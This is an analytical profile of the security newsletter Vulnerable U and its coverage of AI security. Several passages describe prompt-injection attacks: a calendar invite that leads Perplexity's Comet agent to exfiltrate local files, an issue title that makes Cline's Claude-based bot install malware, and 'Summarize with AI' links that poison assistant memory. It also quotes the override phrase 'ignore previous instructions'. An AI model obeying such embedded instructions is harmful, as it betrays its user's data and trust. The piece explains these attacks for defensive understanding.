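Johansen started the marketing agency after noticing that the firms security companies hired knew marketing but not security. By 2025 it had about 25 people, including journalists and security practitioners who wrote articles on the side. The agency also ran clients' social media accounts. Johansen still wrote every issue of the newsletter and appeared in every video. Staff handled the sponsors' calendar, logos and links, and made sure that two competitors did not appear in the same week.

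He had also just launched a paid tier, where he planned to return to the theme of mental health by asking successful people in security about their worst moments. When he polled readers before the launch, far more said no than yes, many because they did not want more email. Those who said yes often asked for a community where they could talk to one another. He held off at first because he did not want to open a chat channel with only six people in it. He polled readers again in January 2026 and got an encouraging response (VulnU, 2026). By May, Vulnerable U's home page, *Cybersecurity intelligence for the people defending the internet*, was advertising a community with monthly discussions of security incidents, led by the people who had investigated them.

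The home page also offers staff training. Employees get two-minute lessons about real attacks by email or workplace chat instead of the usual 45-minute video. According to the website's "about" text, Vulnerable U also offers security briefings for company boards, and Johansen started it because security teams struggled to communicate with everyone else. That may well be why he started the training business, but he gave a different reason for the newsletter in 2023. Short lessons are probably easier to sit through, but the home page has no results showing whether employees who take them fall for fewer attacks.

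Companies in the industry Johansen covers pay him in two ways, as sponsors and as marketing clients. According to the career profile, he also invests in young security companies and sits on the advisory board of one, Ghost Security. He told Growth In Reverse that he had enough demand to turn sponsors down and accepted only companies he believed in.

Vulnerable U labels its advertisements. Palo Alto Networks sponsored issue 158, which has a clearly marked item promoting one of the company's guides. In the same issue, without a label, Johansen recommended his own video about a report from Unit 42, Palo Alto's research team, and called the report "absolute gold". He may simply have liked it, and nothing suggests that Palo Alto paid for the praise, but a reader who didn't know who owned Unit 42 would have missed the connection.

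Working for himself has not ended the overwork Johansen warns about. In January 2026, when he had fallen behind on some commitments, he wrote that during bad weeks in your own business "there is nobody to handle stuff".

### Counting the audience

The newsletter had nearly 30,000 subscribers when Growth In Reverse interviewed Johansen in 2025, and he expected it to pass that number the same day. Its feed listed more than 32,000 readers in March 2026. The most recent figure, from a copy of the home page stored on 24 May 2026, is more than 33,000. All three figures come from Johansen or the company. If they are right, growth has slowed a good deal, since the first 30,000 subscribers took a little over two years and the next 3,000 took most of another year.

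Johansen had about 10,000 Twitter followers when he started the newsletter, and he guessed that 1,500 to 2,000 people signed up in the first few months because they already knew him. Later he spent part of the sponsorship money on growth. His best method was to pay other security and technology newsletters about $2 for each reader they sent him, and 50% to 60% of those readers opened the emails. Another service brought in a few thousand people, but only about 20% of them opened the emails. Some wrote to say they had never signed up, and he stopped using the service.

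Even the open rates are unreliable. A newsletter usually counts an email as opened when the reader's mail program fetches an invisible image from the sender's server, and security people tend to block such images. Johansen removed about 8,000 apparently inactive subscribers, then stopped the practice because some came back to complain that they read every issue. His subscriber count may therefore slightly understate interest compared with the counts of newsletters that never remove anyone.

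The home page claims a much larger following of more than 300,000 "practitioners" across the newsletter, YouTube and other platforms. That total is believable, since Johansen had about 129,000 followers on Instagram alone in 2025, but it is not a count of newsletter readers. He estimated that only hundreds of his Instagram followers had ever subscribed to the newsletter.

The people in Johansen's audience can't all be security practitioners. When he streamed live on TikTok, he said, nearly all the questions were about how to get a first job in security. He had avoided making videos on that subject, although they would have brought more subscribers, because he wanted to talk to people already working in the field, who were also the people his sponsors wanted to reach.

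## What Vulnerable U reports and what Johansen says about AI

Issue 158 of Vulnerable U, signed by Johansen, went out on Friday 6 March 2026. Two hours later, the newsletter's website published a longer version of one of the issue's stories, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (2026), under the byline "Newsroom". The article covers Google's yearly count of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists, and makes the same points as the version in the issue.

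The issue takes about eight minutes to read. Johansen greets readers with "Howdy friends!" and writes a few paragraphs about his own week, this time about trying to stop complaining that he had too much to do. He then lists links to things he has recently written, heard, said or read, a section that also appeared in a March 2024 issue. The list began with the news that he would give the main talk, on AI in security, at a conference for security executives who scuba dive, though he still had to learn to dive. The issue ends, after the news items, with some jokes from social media and a note about how much he owes to community, which is identical to the one in a July 2023 issue.

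The news section has eight items and two advertisements, both marked "Sponsored". Each item has a headline that links to the original report, followed by two or three short paragraphs that mix summary with opinion. The first item covers suspicious activity on an FBI network used to manage wiretaps. Johansen notes that officials had released almost no technical detail, suggests that intruders might want to learn whom the FBI is watching, and adds, "And now I'm speculating."

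Johansen told Growth In Reverse that he picks the 10 to 15 stories he thinks deserve attention and tries to leave out the week's biggest story, because readers will see it everywhere else. He doesn't follow this strictly. Issue 158 had only eight stories, and one was about the war with Iran.

### One story in several formats

Johansen streams live on YouTube and Twitch on Tuesday and Thursday mornings, partly to collect the week's news and discuss it with viewers. In January 2026 he planned to record separate YouTube videos during the streams so he could publish more, according to VulnU. The website's articles also reuse the recordings. In the week of issue 158, three articles included clips from the same YouTube video, and all three stories were also in the Friday email.

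The "Newsroom" byline makes it hard to tell who wrote these articles. Many are in the first person, and in the one about Iran the writer recalls running cloud and container security architecture at a large bank, which matches Johansen's job at Bank of America. The opinions are probably his, but someone else may have turned the recordings into prose. His statement that he writes every issue of the newsletter himself may not apply to the articles.

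Johansen has made mistakes by commenting quickly on other people's reports. In April 2025 he posted a summary of a whistleblower's testimony about DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and complained that media coverage "wasn't detailed enough". Jenna McLaughlin of NPR had broken the story with an investigation of more than 7,000 words that contained almost everything in his thread. Johansen apologised for not checking who had broken it, and explained that he had gone straight to the testimony and started summarising, "like I always do".

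In 2026 he also shared a warning, supposedly from the US military, that apps such as Uber and Snapchat were compromised. The military said it had issued no such warning. The article about Iran acknowledged this but said soldiers would still be wise not to broadcast their location.

### AirSnitch and the case for public Wi-Fi

Johansen is more careful with technical claims. In a 2026 conference paper, researchers described AirSnitch, an attack on Wi-Fi networks that headlines said "breaks Wi-Fi encryption". Johansen wondered at first whether Wi-Fi security had gone back 15 years. He then looked into the attack, which actually defeats a router feature called client isolation.

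A bookshop might offer customers free Wi-Fi from the same equipment that serves its office. Client isolation should stop a customer's laptop from exchanging data with the office computers. AirSnitch causes the network to misidentify devices, so the laptop can impersonate an office computer and receive data meant for it. The attacker must already be on the network and doesn't break the Wi-Fi encryption.

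Most of the sensitive data would still be unreadable, because HTTPS encrypts it from the browser to the website. Johansen therefore saw little reason to change the advice for ordinary users. He describes himself as "famously pro public Wi-Fi" and has logged in to his bank from hotels and airports. He thinks the bigger danger is a fake sign-in page that prompts people for a password when they join the network. The longer article in Vulnerable U adds that companies whose guests and staff share Wi-Fi equipment have more reason to worry.

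This is a sensible reading, although his own uneventful logins prove little, since he might not have noticed an interception. The researchers also demonstrated ways to steal cookies and send browsers to false addresses, some of which the article describes as more theoretical than proven. Both the issue and the article kept a headline saying that AirSnitch "bypasses Wi-Fi encryption", which is close to the claim Johansen was correcting.

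He has also objected to exaggeration about AI. In issue 156, he was annoyed by scare stories about OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and wrote that "there are legitimate concerns, we don't need to make stuff up like this."

### A calendar invitation that leaks files

Prompt injection is one of the legitimate concerns. In *January 2026 Archives*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) imagines a customer at a drive-through who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash. A person would refuse, but a language model may comply. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them.

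Issue 158 of Vulnerable U described an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent that reads pages and takes actions in the browser for its user. Zenity Labs, a security research team, attacked Comet with a calendar invitation that looked normal to anyone skimming it. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting and help prepare for it, Comet also read the attacker's instructions in the invitation and merged them with the user's request. It then browsed folders on the user's computer, opened a sensitive file and sent the contents to the attacker's website. In one version of the attack, Comet warned the user only after sending the data, and in another it gave no warning.

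The newsletter called this a "zero-click" attack. The term is a slight exaggeration, since the user had to ask Comet to deal with the invitation, but the request was ordinary and involved no suspicious link.

Zenity reported the problem on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity rated it critical. Zenity confirmed a fix on 13 February 2026, nearly four months later. Comet's code now blocks the agent from opening local files, regardless of the model's output. Johansen wrote that the fix blocked the demonstrated attack but not the broader class of attacks.

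A Newsroom article about OpenClaw helps explain why. It cites the programmer Simon Willison's warning about a "lethal trifecta" in agents that can see private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Comet had all three. The fix removed its access to one kind of private data, the files on the computer, but an agent that can read its user's calendar and visit websites still has all three.

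### Permissions and unpredictability

The next item in issue 158 covered CVE-2026-0628, a flaw in Chrome. Google had added a panel to the browser for Gemini, its AI assistant, and a malicious extension with only basic permissions could take it over. The extension could then turn on the camera and microphone without asking, take local files, capture screenshots of secure websites or show a phishing page in what looked like part of Chrome. Chrome treated requests to the Gemini app differently in the panel than in an ordinary tab, but extensions could interfere with both. An extension could use the AI panel's permissions much as Johansen had used those of a flawed extension in 2011. The item doesn't mention a fix, though its headline uses the past tense ("allowed").

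Johansen argued from the two cases that prompt injection, malicious extensions and cross-site scripting do more damage when the browser contains "over-permissioned autonomous pieces of software". The safeguards on this software are easy to get around, he wrote, and it is "completely nondeterministic", meaning that the same input can produce different actions. He expected the problem to get worse before it got better.

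The evidence is stronger for his point about permissions than for his point about unpredictability. In the Chrome case, the extension got its new powers from the panel, and nothing in the newsletter's account depends on how the model behaved. A predictable assistant with the same access would have been just as useful to the attacker.

The model's behaviour matters much more in the Comet case. Zenity stressed that its attack exploited no software bug, because Comet was reading, planning and acting as its designers intended. But Comet followed the wrong person's instructions, and doing so every time would have been no safer. Unpredictability is mainly a problem for defenders, because an agent that ignores a hidden instruction in 99 tests may still follow it in the hundredth. Testing therefore can't give the assurance that a fixed rule in the code can.

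Perplexity solved the immediate problem with a fixed rule of this kind, which took a permission away. This supports Johansen's diagnosis and suggests that companies can limit the damage without first making their models trustworthy. The OpenClaw article makes the same case: "a prompt is not a security boundary".

His prediction is harder to assess. The Google report in the same issue counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023, and found that attacks on browsers had fallen significantly. The Newsroom article suggested that better browser protections might be forcing attackers to go elsewhere. Agents could undo some of that progress, since Zenity didn't have to break through any of those protections. But the Comet attack was a demonstration and the Chrome flaw was a research finding, and neither item reports any victims.

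Issue 156 had two examples from outside the laboratory. Cline, an AI coding assistant with 5 million installs, used a bot built on Anthropic's Claude model to sort problem reports. Anyone could file a report, and instructions in its title could make the bot install malicious software. Someone then published an altered version of one of Cline's programs, though it did little harm. Cline had ignored warnings for six weeks but fixed the problem within an hour of public disclosure. Johansen wrote that "the whole internet is now untrusted input."

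The other example came from Microsoft, which had found about 50 cases, from 31 companies, of a trick involving "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. The button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, which could influence its later recommendations.

Microsoft advised users to check such links and review what their assistant had remembered. The Newsroom article argued that 20 years of similar advice about phishing had not worked for most people, and that AI companies should stop a single link from changing an assistant's long-term memory. This is the "paved path" approach Johansen favoured at Reddit. The approach seems right here, because few users will look at the hidden part of the request.

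### AI as a security tool

Johansen is more optimistic about AI that repairs software. In February 2026 Anthropic added a feature to Claude that finds security flaws in code and suggests fixes, and shares in several security companies fell. Vulnerable U called the fall an overreaction in issue 157. Johansen believed that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model was already beating many specialised security tools, though he gave no measurements. He was most interested in the suggested fixes, because security companies had been trying to automate repairs for 15 years with little success.

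But he also wrote that finding a bug and fixing it were "two very different things at ecosystem scale". According to the longer article, after a model proposes a repair, whoever is responsible for the software must still exist and be willing to act, someone must test and distribute the fix, and every organisation that uses the software must decide whether installing it might break something. Johansen had spent years on that last step at Bank of America.

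Anthropic later published evidence that supports him. The company used a newer model, Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for flaws, and tracked what happened to each one. The number of flaws remaining fell steeply at every stage, which Anthropic attributed to the human effort needed to verify and fix them. Its staff or an outside firm had to reproduce each flaw, reassess how serious it was, check whether a fix already existed and write a detailed report for the software's maintainers.

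Johansen was also measured about criminals' use of AI. Issue 157 described a Russian-speaking attacker who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate network security devices in over 55 countries in just over a month. Johansen called AI a "force multiplier" for someone who seemed to have little skill, but noted that the attacker had mostly scanned for exposed devices and tried weak passwords, and had moved on from well-protected targets.

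The same issue covers a man who wanted to steer his robot vacuum with a game controller. He asked Claude to work out how the vacuum communicated, and found that he could reach about 7,000 other people's vacuums. Johansen blamed the manufacturer, whose server didn't check who owned which machine.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and regulation

Issue 157 opened with a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Johansen took Anthropic's side and called these limits "two lines that should be obvious". The Pentagon had asked two large defence contractors how much they depended on Claude, a possible first step toward declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Newsroom article described the government's threats as contradictory, because the government was also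 considering an emergency law to force Anthropic to supply the same product.

He was less sympathetic when Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Johansen compared the complaint to saying that someone could copy Google's algorithm "by searching a lot". The comparison is weak because AI companies also distill their own models to make cheaper versions, as the Newsroom article explains, so the answers evidently contain something worth copying. He also thought it ironic that Anthropic complained when AI companies had trained their models on other people's work. That objection is about fairness and doesn't depend on how well distillation works.

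He supported a British plan to make platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. The plan followed a scandal over sexual images of real people made by the chatbot Grok. Issues 156 to 158 contain no statement on general rules for AI models, catastrophic risk or alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), so they give no basis for guessing his position on these topics. The opinions he expresses date from February and March 2026, and he may have changed his mind since.

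### The sponsor's research in the news

The report on the Chrome flaw and the one Johansen called "absolute gold" both came from Unit 42, which is part of Palo Alto, the sponsor of issue 158. The issue therefore featured its sponsor's research twice outside the marked advertisement. The previous issue carried a sponsored invitation to a Palo Alto event, in which the writer described spending "all day" with the company's experts. Vulnerable U's home page also lists Palo Alto among the organisations whose practitioners trust the newsletter.

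This is a possible conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that the sponsor influenced the coverage. A flaw that gives extensions access to a camera through Chrome is news whoever finds it, and issue 158 also had two items based on Google's research without any advertisement from Google. Johansen's warning about agents wasn't especially convenient for his advertisers. The issue's other sponsor, Cotool, sells AI agents that investigate and respond to attacks, and it advertised operations that grow "without constant human intervention". Three items later, Johansen told readers that agents had too many permissions and safeguards that were easy to bypass.
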